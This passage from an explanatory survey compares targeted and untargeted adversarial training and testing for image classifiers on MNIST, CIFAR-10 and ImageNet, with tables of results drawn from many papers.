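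In a separate MNIST test, ordinary cost-sensitive training, which gives more weight to costly mistakes on clean images, was no substitute for cost-sensitive robust training. It reduced the average cost of mistakes on clean images from 0.054 to 0.016, but the certified cost under attack stayed at 85.197. Cost-sensitive robust training reduced the certified cost to 0.915.

The effect on other errors is harder to determine because Zhang and Evans' tables give certified error only for the errors their method protects against. They argue that training against every error uses much of a network's capacity on unimportant ones, which implies that their method gains by giving up some protection against those. On MNIST, a network without any robust training had a certified error of 100% for every pair of classes, so protection against the other errors could drop a long way, though shared weights may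 preserve some of it.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Learning with Cost-Sensitive Classes*, acknowledge the trade-off more directly. They combine a cost matrix with adversarial training to protect chosen classes, such as large banknotes in a system that identifies dollar bills. They say this may somewhat reduce accuracy on other classes, but they report better average accuracy under attack than existing methods. Average accuracy can rise even when accuracy on some unprotected classes falls.

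More recent work goes beyond small networks and toy tasks. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (2023) derives its guarantees from the classifier's predictions on many noisy copies of an input, and includes tests on medical datasets. Cost-sensitive protection suits medical data because mistaking a cancerous growth for a harmless one is usually worse than the reverse.

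All these methods depend on the engineer correctly predicting which errors an attacker would want. In one task, Zhang and Evans imagine a forger who alters a cheque so that a machine reads a larger digit. They set the cost of each such error to the square of the difference between the digits, so reading a 1 as a 9 has a cost of 64 and reading it as a 2 has a cost of 1. Errors in the other direction, such as reading a 9 as a 1, have a cost of zero, so training does not protect against them. This suits a bank worried about people who cash cheques, but a person who writes a cheque would gain from having a digit read as a smaller one.

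## What happened when ImageNet models were trained on targeted attacks?

From 2016 to 2018, the best-known attempts to make ImageNet classifiers robust trained them on targeted attacks, with the least likely class or a random class as the target. Other researchers then tested some of these networks with untargeted attacks. If training on targeted attacks leaves a network vulnerable to attacks toward other classes, its accuracy should drop in this test. Accuracy did drop, in one case from 42.6% to 7.5%, but the two tests also differed in other ways, and a network that was never trained on targeted attacks did no better.

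### Why researchers chose targets

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, trained their ImageNet networks only on targeted attacks and reported only targeted results. One reason they gave was that ImageNet has many nearly identical classes, such as dog breeds, so errors caused by untargeted attacks may not mean much.

That is an argument about which errors to count, and engineers can discount near misses without using targets. Top-5 accuracy, for example, counts an image as correct if the true class is among the model's five most likely classes. Kurakin and colleagues report that when an ordinarily trained network faced a 20-step untargeted attack at a budget of 16/255, the true class came first for 25.9% of the images and in the top five for 28.8%. It came second to fifth for only about 3%, so the attack usually did more than swap the true class with its nearest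 neighbour. Many of the errors could still be between dog breeds, since ImageNet has more than a hundred.

The other reason was label leaking, which Kurakin and colleagues discovered when they trained an ImageNet network on FGSM images. FGSM computes its step from the true label, and a single step produces a simple pattern that depends on that label. A network trained on these images can learn to infer the label from the pattern. It may then correctly label an FGSM image of a pig even if it would mistake the original photograph for a cow.

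| Attack in both training and testing | Clean accuracy | ε = 2 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, using the true label | 76.6% | 86.2% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

At ε = 8, the FGSM-trained network was 12 points more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones, so the attack was helping it. A step towards the least likely class doesn't use the true label, and accuracy under that attack stayed below clean accuracy. Researchers had missed the effect on MNIST because it was small there. When Kurakin and colleagues rechecked the MNIST network from the original FGSM work, they found only 79 leaked labels in 10,000 test images.

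Label leaking disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because many steps produce more varied patterns. Label leaking is therefore a reason to avoid training on FGSM, but not to avoid untargeted attacks with several steps.

Kurakin and colleagues also compared several one-step training attacks, using FGSM as the test:

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|
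| None | 76.8% | 36.7% |
| FGSM, true label | 74.9% | 83.2% |
| FGSM, model's predicted label | 76.4% | 40.0% |
| One step towards a random class | 76.4% | 72.5% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 76.3% | 72.2% |
| Random sign noise | 76.5% | 32.7% |

Label leaking inflates the 83.2% for ordinary FGSM. Using the model's predicted label instead of the true one avoids the leak and keeps the attack untargeted, but it gave almost no protection. Training on either of the two targeted attacks gave the most protection, with similar results for both. The comparison covers only single-step attacks, so it does not show how well any of these networks would resist attacks that take more steps.

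### One step towards the least likely class

For their main experiment, Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3, a standard image network of the time, with one-step attacks towards the least likely class. Each of 50 machines replaced 16 images in every batch of 32 with altered copies. An altered image counted 0.3 times as much as a clean one in the loss, so the altered half of each batch had 23% of the total weight. They also drew a new budget between 0 and 16 for each altered image, because networks trained at one fixed budget became robust only to that budget.

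The table compares this network with an ordinarily trained one. The iterative attacks took 20 steps.

| Test attack, ε = 16 | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One step, least likely class | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Iterative, least likely class | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| Iterative, untargeted | 25.9% | 23.2% |

The network was almost as accurate against the attack used in training as on clean images, but it was almost always wrong against the iterative form of that attack. Both attacks aim for the least likely class, so a change of target does not explain the failure. The network had learned to resist a single step, much like the CIFAR-10 networks that were trained on one-step attacks and scored 0% under PGD. Smaller budgets helped only a little. At ε = 4, the network was 7.5% accurate under the iterative attack, compared with 5.5% for the ordinary network.

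Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative attacks, but this took a lot of computation and gave no robustness. They suggested much larger networks might be necessary.

The last row of the table seems to contradict the union argument, because the network classified far more images correctly under the untargeted attack than under the targeted one. An ideal untargeted attack would have left accuracy at 1.5% or lower, so this one must have failed to find many errors. One possible cause is that the cross-entropy gradient becomes very small when a network is confident, though Kurakin and colleagues do not explain the gap. From these figures, a researcher in 2016 could reasonably have concluded that targeted attacks were the stronger attacks to train on.

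### Adversarial Logit Pairing

Kannan and colleagues returned to multi-step training in 2018, with PGD attacks towards chosen targets. They trained on clean and altered images together and added a penalty on the distance between the two sets of logits. With x′ as the altered image and z(x) as the full list of logits for x, the loss for one image is roughly

L(x, y) + L(x′, y) + λ · D(z(x), z(x′))

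where D measures the distance and λ sets the size of the penalty. In the toy example from the start, the pig photograph has logits of 4, 2 and 1 before the attack and 2.0, 2.6 and 2.3 after it, and the penalty pulls these two lists together. Kannan and colleagues argue that ordinary adversarial training only teaches a network that both images show a pig. The penalty adds the information that the altered image is closer to this photograph than to other photographs of pigs.

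At a budget of 16/255, they reported 27.9% accuracy under attack. The same training without the penalty reached 3.9%, and the network from the 2016 experiment reached 1.5%. Each figure is the lowest accuracy across eight targeted attacks, which took at most ten steps and aimed at either a random class or the least likely one.

Engstrom and colleagues tested a network that the designers had released with their code. Raising the number of PGD steps from the default of 20 to 100 significantly reduced its accuracy. They then wrote their own PGD attack and ran it for up to 1,000 steps.

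| Attack at 16/255 | Accuracy | Target success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original claim: targeted, up to 10 steps | 27.9% | – |
| Random targets, up to 1,000 steps | 0.6% | 98.6% |
| Untargeted, up to 1,000 steps | 0.1% | – |

The attack needed more steps on this network than on an ordinarily trained one, but it eventually reduced the accuracy of both to roughly 0%. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images and found that the defence sometimes made the loss surface bumpier, which slows a gradient search without removing the adversarial examples.

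In private correspondence, Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but said that the figures in their paper came from different models, which they had not released. The published descriptions are consistent with this, since the paper reports on Inception v3, whereas the released network was a residual network. The 0.6% figure therefore applies to the released network and does not directly test the 27.9% claim.

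Whichever network is the right one to judge, this failure is not evidence for the objection that targeted attacks do not maximise the loss of the true label, though the objection may still be correct. The defence failed against random targets, one of the kinds of attack its designers had used to test it. The targeted attack had already reduced accuracy to 0.6%, so removing the target could lower it by at most another 0.6 points.

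### Random targets and a stronger training attack

A better test needs a network that withstands long targeted attacks. Xie, Wu and colleagues trained one later that year in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018). They trained only on adversarial images, each made with 30 PGD steps of size 1/255 toward a randomly chosen class, within a budget of 16/255. The attack started from a random point in 80% of the batches and from the clean image in the rest.

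They also changed the network. Inside an image network, each layer produces a grid of features that describe different parts of the picture. Xie and colleagues noticed that small changes to the pixels created strong features in parts of the grid where there was nothing relevant to see. They added four blocks that replace the feature xᵢ at each position i with a weighted average over all positions j,

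yᵢ = (1/C) · Σ f(xᵢ, xⱼ) · xⱼ

where f gives the weights and C rescales their sum. Averaging smooths out isolated noise, but can also blur useful detail, so each block adds the result back to the original features.

| Network | Clean accuracy | 10-step attack | 2,000-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 62.3% | 52.5% | 39.2% |
| ResNet-152 with denoising | 65.3% | 55.7% | 42.6% |

The attacks in the table all used random targets, and Xie and colleagues counted any misclassification as an error, even if the model didn't predict the target class. Increasing the attack from 1,000 to 2,000 steps made little further difference, so a longer attack of this kind would probably not have reduced accuracy much more.

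The denoising blocks added about three points. Most of the lead over Adversarial Logit Pairing came from the training, since the plain ResNet-152 reached 52.5% accuracy against a ten-step attack. Kannan and colleagues had reached only 3.9% with plain targeted PGD training at the same budget. The two teams used different networks and training schedules, and Kannan and colleagues also trained on clean images, so it is hard to say which difference mattered most. But targeted training could clearly produce a network that resisted long attacks towards random targets.

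A network based on the same method also won the defence track of a 2018 competition. It correctly classified 50.6% of the images under all 48 unknown attacks, which had a budget of 32/255. These were black-box attacks, made without access to the network's parameters, so they were much weaker than PGD run directly on it. The network's accuracy was 40.4% under a direct 100-step attack with a budget of 16/255.

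### The same networks without a target

Qin and colleagues attacked the published 16/255 networks both with and without a target. For each image, they ran the attack for 200 steps from each of 20 random starting points and counted it as a success if any run succeeded. The untargeted attack maximised the margin loss, and the random-target attack maximised one fixed class's lead over the true class.

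They also trained a network with their own method, which penalises curvature in the loss surface and never uses a target. They compared it at 4/255 with their own recreations of plain adversarial training and the denoising network.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, untargeted attack | Success rate, random targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained and tested at 16/255** | | | |
| Adversarial training, random targets | 64.1% | 6.3% | 40.0% |
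| Denoising, random targets | 66.8% | 7.5% | 38.0% |
| Curvature penalty, no targets | 51.2% | 6.1% | 43.8% |
| **Trained and tested at 4/255** | | | |
| Adversarial training | 69.2% | 39.7% | 0.5% |
| Denoising | 69.7% | 38.9% | 0.4% |
| Curvature penalty, no targets | 72.7% | 47.0% | 0.4% |

The denoising network's 7.5% is 35 points below the 42.6% that Xie and colleagues measured with random targets. Not all of this gap comes from removing the target, because Qin and colleagues also used a different loss, a different optimiser and 20 starting points per image. They tested only the first 1,000 images, whereas Xie and colleagues used all 50,000.

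The random-target column avoids most of these problems because the same team ran both attacks with the same settings. The untargeted attack reduced the denoising network's accuracy from 66.8% to 7.5%, so it made correct predictions wrong on at least 59.3% of the images. The random-target attack produced its target class on 38.0%. So for at least 21.3% of the images, the attacker could make a correct prediction wrong but could not make the network predict the randomly chosen class.

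The gap also appears in the network with the curvature penalty, which was trained without targets, so it does not show that training on targets caused the vulnerability to untargeted attacks. At 4/255, the untargeted attack changed at least 25.7% of that network's answers, while the random-target attack succeeded on 0.4% of the images.

The relevant comparison is therefore between networks trained with and without targets, under the same untargeted attack and budget. At 16/255, the network with the curvature penalty, which was trained without targets, had 6.1% accuracy, slightly below both networks trained on random targets. It classified only 14 fewer images in 1,000 correctly than the denoising network. Under the attack, it kept about 12% of its clean accuracy, compared with 10% and 11% for the two trained on targets. If training on targets were the main cause of the collapse, the network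 trained without them should have done clearly better.

This control is far from perfect, because the curvature penalty is a different training method and its network was 13 to 16 points less accurate on clean images. Untargeted PGD training at 16/255 on the same ResNet-152 would have been a cleaner comparison, and it might have done better than 6.1%. Still, the results show that training without targets was not enough to make a network robust at this budget.

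Qin and colleagues suspect that 16/255 is too large. When they inspected images from their attacks, they saw faint parts of other objects on top of the original. In a photograph of a bobsled, the attack had removed the kerb beside the track and drawn faint shapes on the white background. The correct label is then less certain, so a network can hardly be expected to ignore every such change.

Kurakin and colleagues had used the same budget because people usually see such changes as slight noise. Both observations can be right, because attacks on an ordinary network can succeed with patterns that look like noise, while attacks on a more robust network may need recognisable patterns to succeed.

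The size of the budget also affects which test is informative. At 16/255, the untargeted attack left all three networks with 6% to 8% accuracy, which makes them hard to tell apart. Random-target attacks left more room for differences at this budget and made the defences look much more successful. At 4/255, the untargeted test was more useful, with accuracy ranging from 38.9% to 47.0%, while the random-target success rate was about 0.5% for every network and so barely distinguished them.

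### Untargeted training at 4/255

Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*, describe untargeted attacks at 4/255 as the most common setting for ImageNet, and say they are harder to defend against than the targeted attacks in earlier work by Xie and Yuille. They trained with two PGD steps and tested with 40. Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, used the same 4/255 budget with five steps.

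Larger networks and longer training then raised robust accuracy quickly. Swin-L, a vision transformer released by Liu and colleagues in 2023, has about 197 million parameters. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports that Swin-L's designers trained it for 300 epochs using three-step PGD with a perturbation budget of 4/255. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at that budget.

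| Network | PGD steps in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B, from Mo and colleagues (2022) | 5 | 74.4% | 38.6% |
| ViT-B/16, from Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022) | 2 | 76.6% | 53.5% |
| Swin-L (2023) | 3 | 78.9% | 59.6% |
| MeanSparse Swin-L (2024) | 3, before the added operation | 78.8% | 62.1% |
| AdvXL ViT-g/14 (2024) | 2, then 3 | 83.9% | 71.0% |

Small differences in the table may partly reflect the choice of test images. Swin-L scored 59.6% on one set of 5,000 images, but Reznik and colleagues report 62.3% on a random sample of 1,000.

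According to Bunzel, MeanSparse Swin-L leads the ImageNet ranking on RobustBench. Its score of 62.1% may be somewhat too high, because an attack adapted to MeanSparse removed the method's entire gain on CIFAR-10.

As of late 2026, the highest published ImageNet figure appears to be 71.0%, which Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) obtained with AdvXL in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*. The largest AdvXL network, with about a billion parameters, trained on small versions of the images with two-step PGD, then on larger versions with three-step PGD. Both stages used untargeted attacks.

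Besides ImageNet, the network trained on DataComp-1B, which has about 1.3 billion web images with captions instead of class labels, so the attack needed a different loss. This loss compares each image with all the captions in the batch, using cross-entropy with the image's own caption as the correct class. It also compares each caption with all the images. PGD raises this loss, which pushes the image away from its own caption but not towards any chosen alternative. The other captions in the batch serve as the wrong classes, and those most similar to the image get the most weight in the gradient.

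Scale explains much of the rise from 38.6% to 71.0%. The rise does not measure the benefit of dropping targets, because all the networks in the table were trained in the newer setting. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a ViT-L/16 network trained only on ImageNet had 54.7% accuracy under 20-step PGD. The same type of network reached 62.2% after longer training that included 400 million captioned web images, with the same number of attack steps in each stage.

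## How much changes when only the choice of target changes?

The ImageNet networks differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of training on targets. A few experiments on CIFAR-10 isolate it better, because researchers trained the same network by the same method with and without a target. Random targets lowered robust accuracy there by 0.8 to 5.6 points and raised clean accuracy by 1 to 3.3 points. Some researchers instead use targets to make robustness more even across classes. It is harder to tell how much targets help with that, because these methods usually change other parts of training too.

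### Random targets in place of untargeted attacks

Levi and Kontorovich made the most direct comparison, as a side experiment to their own method. They trained a WideResNet-34-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and tested it with AutoAttack. Medi, Jung and Keuper made a similar comparison using a smaller network, PreActResNet-18, and PGD as the test attack. In the rows below, the perturbation budget during training was the same for every class.

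| Training method | Clean accuracy with random targets | Robust accuracy, untargeted training | Robust accuracy, random targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement, Levi and Kontorovich | up almost 3 points | 51.52% | 45.94% |
| TRADES, Levi and Kontorovich | up 1.07 points | 53.08% | 52.32% |
| Replacement, Medi and colleagues | up 3.3 points | 45.6% | 43.6% |
| Replacement with weight averaging, Medi and colleagues | up 3.3 points | 47.6% | 44.5% |

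All four comparisons show the same tradeoff. Random targets make the training images easier to classify, so the network loses less clean accuracy but is less robust against an attacker who looks for the easiest error.

The direction of the change is more consistent than its size. Levi and Kontorovich's replacement network lost 5.58 points, while Medi and colleagues' lost 2.0. The studies used different networks, test attacks and stopping points. Levi and Kontorovich used early stopping, but Medi and colleagues report the last epoch, by which time robust overfitting has usually lowered accuracy. If untargeted training overfits more, the last epoch understates its advantage. Weight averaging reduces overfitting, and when Medi and colleagues used it, the gap did widen, from 2.0 to 3.1 points.

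With random targets, TRADES lost much less robust accuracy than replacement training did, and Levi and Kontorovich do not explain why. TRADES lost 0.7 points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy gained, while replacement training lost almost two. Lowering β, the weight of the robustness penalty, also raises clean accuracy in TRADES, but when Zhang and colleagues lowered it from 5 to 1, they lost 1.1 points of robust accuracy for each point gained. The two TRADES figures come from different networks and test attacks, so they are only roughly comparable, but random targets do not look like a bad trade-off in TRADES.

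### When altered images have labels of their own

Levi and Kontorovich acknowledge that targeted attacks usually do no better than untargeted ones in standard adversarial training, but argue that their own method is different because it gives altered images their own labels. An untargeted attack on a frog could end at "altered frog", the label that training would give the image anyway. To prevent this, they draw a random target from the 18 labels other than "frog" and "altered frog". They also expect random targets to produce more varied images, whereas untargeted attacks might keep pushing a class into the same few regions.

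They tested three training attacks, again using AutoAttack, with an attacker who knows how the model merges its labels:

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 92.18% | 44.13% |
| Random target | 95.01% | 40.08% |
| Least likely target | 95.67% | 34.42% |

The order follows from how hard each attack's goal is to reach, and the least likely class is the hardest. When an attack rarely gets near its target, the altered images remain easy to classify, so training on them is close to training on clean ones. The network trained on least likely targets was even slightly more accurate on clean images than an ordinarily trained network, which scored 95.43%.

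These figures seem to say that an engineer who wants more robustness should drop the targets. But Levi and Kontorovich also varied the weight that the altered images have in the loss, using random targets throughout, and this produced much the same range of results:

| Weight of altered images, random targets | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95.70% | 34.56% |
| 1 (the default) | 95.01% | 40.08% |
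| 4 | 93.24% | 44.47% |
| 8 | 92.56% | 45.91% |

Halving the weight gave almost the same result as switching to least likely targets. At a weight of 4 or 8, random targets beat the untargeted version on both clean and robust accuracy. Untargeted training might also have improved at other weights, but Levi and Kontorovich did not report those results. Still, in this method the choice of target seems to be largely another way to set how much robustness counts. None of these versions was as robust as standard untargeted training, which reached 51.52% on the same type of network.

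### Why some classes are less robust than others

A network can be very weak on some classes even when its average robust accuracy is much higher. In *TRIX*, a network trained with TRADES kept 49.74% accuracy under AutoAttack, but only 23.11% on its least robust class. The differences between classes grow as the attack budget rises. Accuracy on cats, birds and deer drops quickly, while accuracy on cars and trucks falls gradually.

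A class can be weak because attacks easily push its images into other classes, or because they easily push other images into it. Medi, Grabinski and Keuper (2024), in *Towards Class-wise Robustness Analysis*, measured both on several adversarially trained networks. Under 20-step PGD at 8/255, the networks classified the fewest deer correctly, but their wrong predictions were most often "cat". In a separate test with targeted attacks at 2/255, attacks succeeded more often with "cat" as the target than with "deer". "Airplane" was also a frequent wrong prediction, even though the networks were fairly accurate on airplanes.

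They suggest that cat photographs vary so much that the region a network assigns to "cat" becomes large and complicated, with a border close to almost every other image. The experiments did not directly test this guess about the network's internal representations. The measurements do show that accuracy on each class does not fully predict where attacks succeed.

Untargeted training may make the imbalance worse. Untargeted attacks tend to push images towards similar classes, so training mostly adjusts the borders between classes that are already easy to confuse. In an example from Medi and colleagues, two classes are similar and a third is distinct. No attack pushes images towards the distinct class, so training moves its border outwards, which makes that class safer and leaves the two similar classes with less room. If some attacks target the distinct class, its border cannot move as far.

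### Choosing targets from past mistakes

Medi and colleagues tried to correct this imbalance with FAIR-TAT, which draws each image's target from the classes other than its true one, in proportion to how often the model has wrongly predicted each class. Suppose a model makes 1,000 errors, of which 300 are wrong predictions of "cat", 100 of "dog" and 50 of "deer". A photograph of a dog would get "cat" as its target with probability 300/900, or 33%, and "deer" with 50/900, or about 6%. If targets were uniformly random, each would have a probability of 11%.

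Apart from that exclusion, the choice of target does not depend on the true class. A truck gets "cat" as a target almost as often as a dog does, although the model may rarely confuse trucks with cats. Medi and colleagues say that using the model's mistakes on individual images would work better but would take a lot of computation.

The table compares FAIR-TAT with untargeted training by replacement. "Weakest class" means the lowest class accuracy for CIFAR-10 and the average of the ten lowest class accuracies for CIFAR-100.

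| Measure | CIFAR-10, untargeted | CIFAR-10, FAIR-TAT | CIFAR-100, untargeted | CIFAR-100, FAIR-TAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 83.5% | 85.6% | 53.7% | 61.4% |
| Clean, weakest class | 67.3% | 73.7% | 21.0% | 25.0% |
| PGD | 47.9% | 46.7% | 19.7% | 20.9% |
| PGD, weakest class | 19.6% | 19.7% | 1.6% | 2.2% |
| AutoAttack | 45.7% | 45.0% | 17.8% | 19.5% |
| AutoAttack, weakest class | 15.4% | 18.7% | 1.3% | 1.9% |

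On CIFAR-10, FAIR-TAT lowered average robust accuracy by about a point and raised clean accuracy on the weakest class by 6.4 points. The benefit to that class under attack is less certain, since it was 0.1 points under PGD and 3.3 points under AutoAttack, or 33 of the class's 1,000 test images. Results averaged over five runs were similar, although the clean gain for the weakest class fell to 4.5 points.

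On CIFAR-100, FAIR-TAT raised both clean accuracy and overall robust accuracy, which looks like an exception to the usual trade-off between them. Medi and colleagues credit the larger and more varied set of classes. But when they added weight averaging to both methods, untargeted training reached 23.4% under PGD and FAIR-TAT 23.2%. Most of the original gain in robust accuracy may therefore have come from a reduction in robust overfitting, since these figures also come from the last epoch. Even with weight averaging, FAIR-TAT kept a 3.6-point lead in clean accuracy.

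In this comparison, the budget changes along with the target. FAIR-TAT gives more robust classes larger budgets, so a class with 20% robust accuracy trains at 5.6/255 and one with 70% at 9.6/255. Medi and colleagues say they also varied the budget by class for the other methods in the table, but the budgets were still unequal. Networks resist targeted attacks more often than untargeted ones, so the rule gave targeted attacks larger budgets, which allowed bigger changes.

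Medi and colleagues removed this difference in their supplementary tests by fixing the budget at 8/255 for every class:

| Training attack, fixed budget | Clean, weakest class | PGD, all classes | PGD, weakest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 66.4 ± 1.3% | 45.6 ± 0.2% | 16.9 ± 1.1% |
| Random target | 73.8 ± 2.9% | 43.6 ± 0.7% | 19.0 ± 1.9% |
| Target weighted by past errors | 73.2 ± 1.7% | 43.5 ± 0.6% | 17.7 ± 2.7% |

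Changing only the choice of target raises clean accuracy on the weakest class by about seven points, well beyond the variation between runs. It also clearly lowers average robust accuracy. Robust accuracy on the weakest class rises by one or two points, which could be chance.

Weighting the targets by past errors brought no benefit, which fits Medi and colleagues' own picture of the three classes better than it fits their method. If untargeted training neglects the distinct class, the remedy is to target that class more often, but weighting by past errors targets it less often than random choice does.

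### Targets for strong classes only

The same team changed its approach in *TRIX*, which uses targeted attacks on strong classes and untargeted attacks on weak ones. They reason that training on a class with clear, distinctive features does not require the strongest attack, whereas examples from a class that overlaps with several others have to be protected from being misclassified as any other class.

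To sort the classes, the program averages the probabilities that the network gives to the images of each class. It then goes through the classes in pairs and moves weight from the class the network is more confident about to the other one. If a is the less confident class of the pair and b the more confident, the amount is

λ · S(a, b) · S(b, b)

where S(a, b) is the average probability of "b" on images of a, and λ is 1 for CIFAR-10. Every class starts with a weight of 1. A toy example with three classes gives these weights:

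| Images of | "cat" | "dog" | "truck" | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 60% | 30% | 10% | 1.30 |
| Dogs | 20% | 70% | 10% | 0.88 |
| Trucks | 5% | 5% | 90% | 0.82 |

For cats and dogs, the amount moved is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Cats also gain 0.09 from trucks and end up above the average weight, so their images get untargeted attacks, while images of dogs and trucks get attacks towards random targets. After 70 epochs, the program also uses weights like these to scale each class's budget and its share of the loss on clean images. With the weights above, cats would train at 10.4/255 and trucks at 6.6/255. FAIR-TAT does the reverse, giving its least robust classes the smallest budgets, so how best to set budgets by class seems unsettled.

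*TRIX* reports these results under AutoAttack, with every method built on TRADES. DAFA (Lee et al., 2024) varies the budgets and loss weights by class but uses only untargeted attacks.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Clean, weakest class | Robust accuracy | Robust, weakest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 82.17% | 66.21% | 49.74% | 23.11% |
| With FAIR-TAT | 79.45% | 67.98% | 50.32% | 28.13% |
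| With DAFA | 81.90% | 67.90% | 49.45% | 30.20% |
| With TRIX | 82.68% | 69.98% | 49.09% | 32.65% |

TRIX raised robust accuracy on the weakest class by 9.5 points and lowered the average by only 0.65 points. DAFA gained 7.1 points without using targets, so most of TRIX's gain does not come from the targets. A further test with PGD separates the effects of the method's parts. The table gives robust accuracy on the weakest class, with the average over all classes in brackets.

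| What varies by class | Untargeted attacks only | Targeted attacks for strong classes |
|---|---|---|
| Neither budget nor loss weight | 26.80% (54.46%) | 28.23% (53.86%) |
| Budget | 31.20% (54.56%) | 30.70% (53.45%) |
| Budget and loss weight | 36.50% (54.16%) | 38.90% (53.21%) |

Adding targeted attacks changed accuracy on the weakest class by +1.4, −0.5 and +2.4 points. In the AutoAttack results, the weakest class's accuracy typically varied by about a point between runs, so these changes are weak evidence of a benefit. Average accuracy fell each time, by 0.6 to 1.1 points. Budgets and loss weights added almost ten points to the weakest class without any targeted attacks.

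*TRIX* also offers a mathematical argument for the mixture, but the argument has a gap, so the case for the mixture rests on the experiments. The paper places the classes along a line and requires a linear score that is higher for one class than for all the others. It concludes that the required weights grow with the number of classes, which would make untargeted attacks harder to defend against. For a class in the middle of the line, no such score exists, because a linear function cannot be higher in the middle than on both sides. For a class at the end, separating it from its nearest neighbour also separates it from the rest, so the weights need not grow.

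Those experiments conflict with the earlier work on one point. When the team replaced every attack in TRADES with a random-target attack, accuracy on weak classes such as cat and dog was lower than with ordinary TRADES, both on clean images and under attack, while accuracy on strong classes improved slightly. In replacement training, random targets had raised clean accuracy on the weakest class by about seven points. FAIR-TAT's results with TRADES don't resolve the conflict. In Medi and colleagues' five runs, FAIR-TAT left accuracy on the weakest class about the same under PGD (25.5% compared with 25.9%) and raised it from 18.7% to 20.8% under AutoAttack. In the *TRIX* comparison, it raised accuracy under attack by five points on the weakest class and by 0.6 points on average, but lowered clean accuracy by 2.7 points, the reverse of the usual tradeoff.

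An engineer who wants the highest average robust accuracy therefore has little reason to train with targeted attacks in the standard methods. Random targets make more sense if the model will mostly be used on clean images and a somewhat less robust model is acceptable. If the goal is to protect the weakest classes from attack, the evidence favours changing the budgets and loss weights first, since adding targets helps those classes little further and usually lowers average robust accuracy.

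### Targeted attacks at prediction time

Targeted attacks can also help a network that has already finished training. Pesso, Bibas and Feder (2021), in *Utilizing Adversarial Targeted Attacks to Boost Adversarial Robustness*, use them to classify an image that an attacker may have altered. Their program takes one FGSM step towards every possible label, records the probability of that label after the step, and rescales the results to add up to 1. In symbols, the score for label t on an image x is

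p(t | x − λ · sign(∇ₓL(x, t)))

where λ is the size of the step. Suppose that an attacker has altered a photograph of a dog so that a model with two classes gives it 55% for "cat" and 45% for "dog". A step towards "cat" might raise "cat" only to 58%, because the attack has already pushed it close to a peak. A step towards "dog" might raise "dog" to 75%. After rescaling, "dog" wins with 56%.

They applied this to a CIFAR-10 network that Carmon and colleagues had adversarially trained. At a budget of about 8/255, robust accuracy rose from 62.7% to 66.4%, even against an attack that took the extra steps into account. Clean accuracy fell from 89.7% to 88.1%. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet at 4/255, accuracy under PGD rose from 42.9% to 48.6%.

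The measured gain on CIFAR-10 depends on the strength of the adapted attack. The sign function gives an attacker no useful gradient, so Pesso and colleagues had to approximate it when they attacked their own defence, and a better approximation might find more errors. An attack that uses only the model's decisions left the defended network with 84.8% accuracy and the undefended one with 78.8%, which is some evidence that the gain is real. The method needs one gradient per label, or ten per image on CIFAR-10. It doesn't change the network's weights, so the result is not evidence about whether attacks used in training should be targeted.

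## How should a model be tested for escape to another class?

The strongest tests run a separate targeted attack towards each of many wrong classes and count any resulting error, whereas training usually runs one untargeted attack per image. If a training attack misses an error, the attack in the next epoch may find it, but every error missed in a test makes the model look safer than it is.

### One search or nine

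An untargeted test attack often maximises the margin loss, which is the lead of the best wrong class:

max over δ of [max over t ≠ y of z(t) − z(y)]

The class t with the highest logit can change from step to step. A multi-targeted attack fixes t, runs a full search, and then moves on to the next class:

for each t ≠ y: max over δ of [z(t) − z(y)]

If every search were perfect, the highest of these leads would equal the untargeted maximum, but a real untargeted search can climb towards a class it cannot reach. A few random starts usually fix this in the one-input example from Gowal and colleagues, but they may hardly help when the input has thousands of pixel values.

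Take a linear classifier for CIFAR-10-sized images with random Gaussian weights, and suppose that a photograph of a pig gives these leads:

| Wrong class | Lead over "pig" before the attack | Most the attack can add | Highest possible lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | −20 | 15 | −5 |
| Airliner | −30 | 40 | 10 |

Only "airliner" is reachable, but the untargeted search raises "cow" because its logit starts 10 above that of "airliner". A random start within the budget almost never puts "airliner" ahead of "cow", because it moves each class's lead only about 1/77 as much as the worst perturbation does, or about 0.5 for "airliner" and 0.2 for "cow". If the changes that raise "cow" have little effect on "airliner", every run ends at a lead of −5 and finds no error. Cross-entropy does no better, because the 10-logit gap gives "cow" about 22,000 times the weight of "airliner" in the gradient. A search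 targeted at "airliner" reaches a lead of 10 from any start.

Extra starts also had little effect on deep networks, even though these are not linear. On four adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, Gowal and colleagues found that accuracy under the untargeted attack stopped falling as they added starts. A targeted attack with one start per target class lowered accuracy more than an untargeted attack with hundreds of starts.

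### How much accuracy the extra searches remove

Qin and colleagues ran both attacks on their CIFAR-10 networks. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) did the same in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, using a 106-layer network trained with extra unlabelled photographs. The budget was 8/255. The first three rows show Wide-ResNet-40-8 networks with softplus, a smooth activation function. The local linearity regularizer is Qin and colleagues' method, which keeps the loss surface nearly linear.

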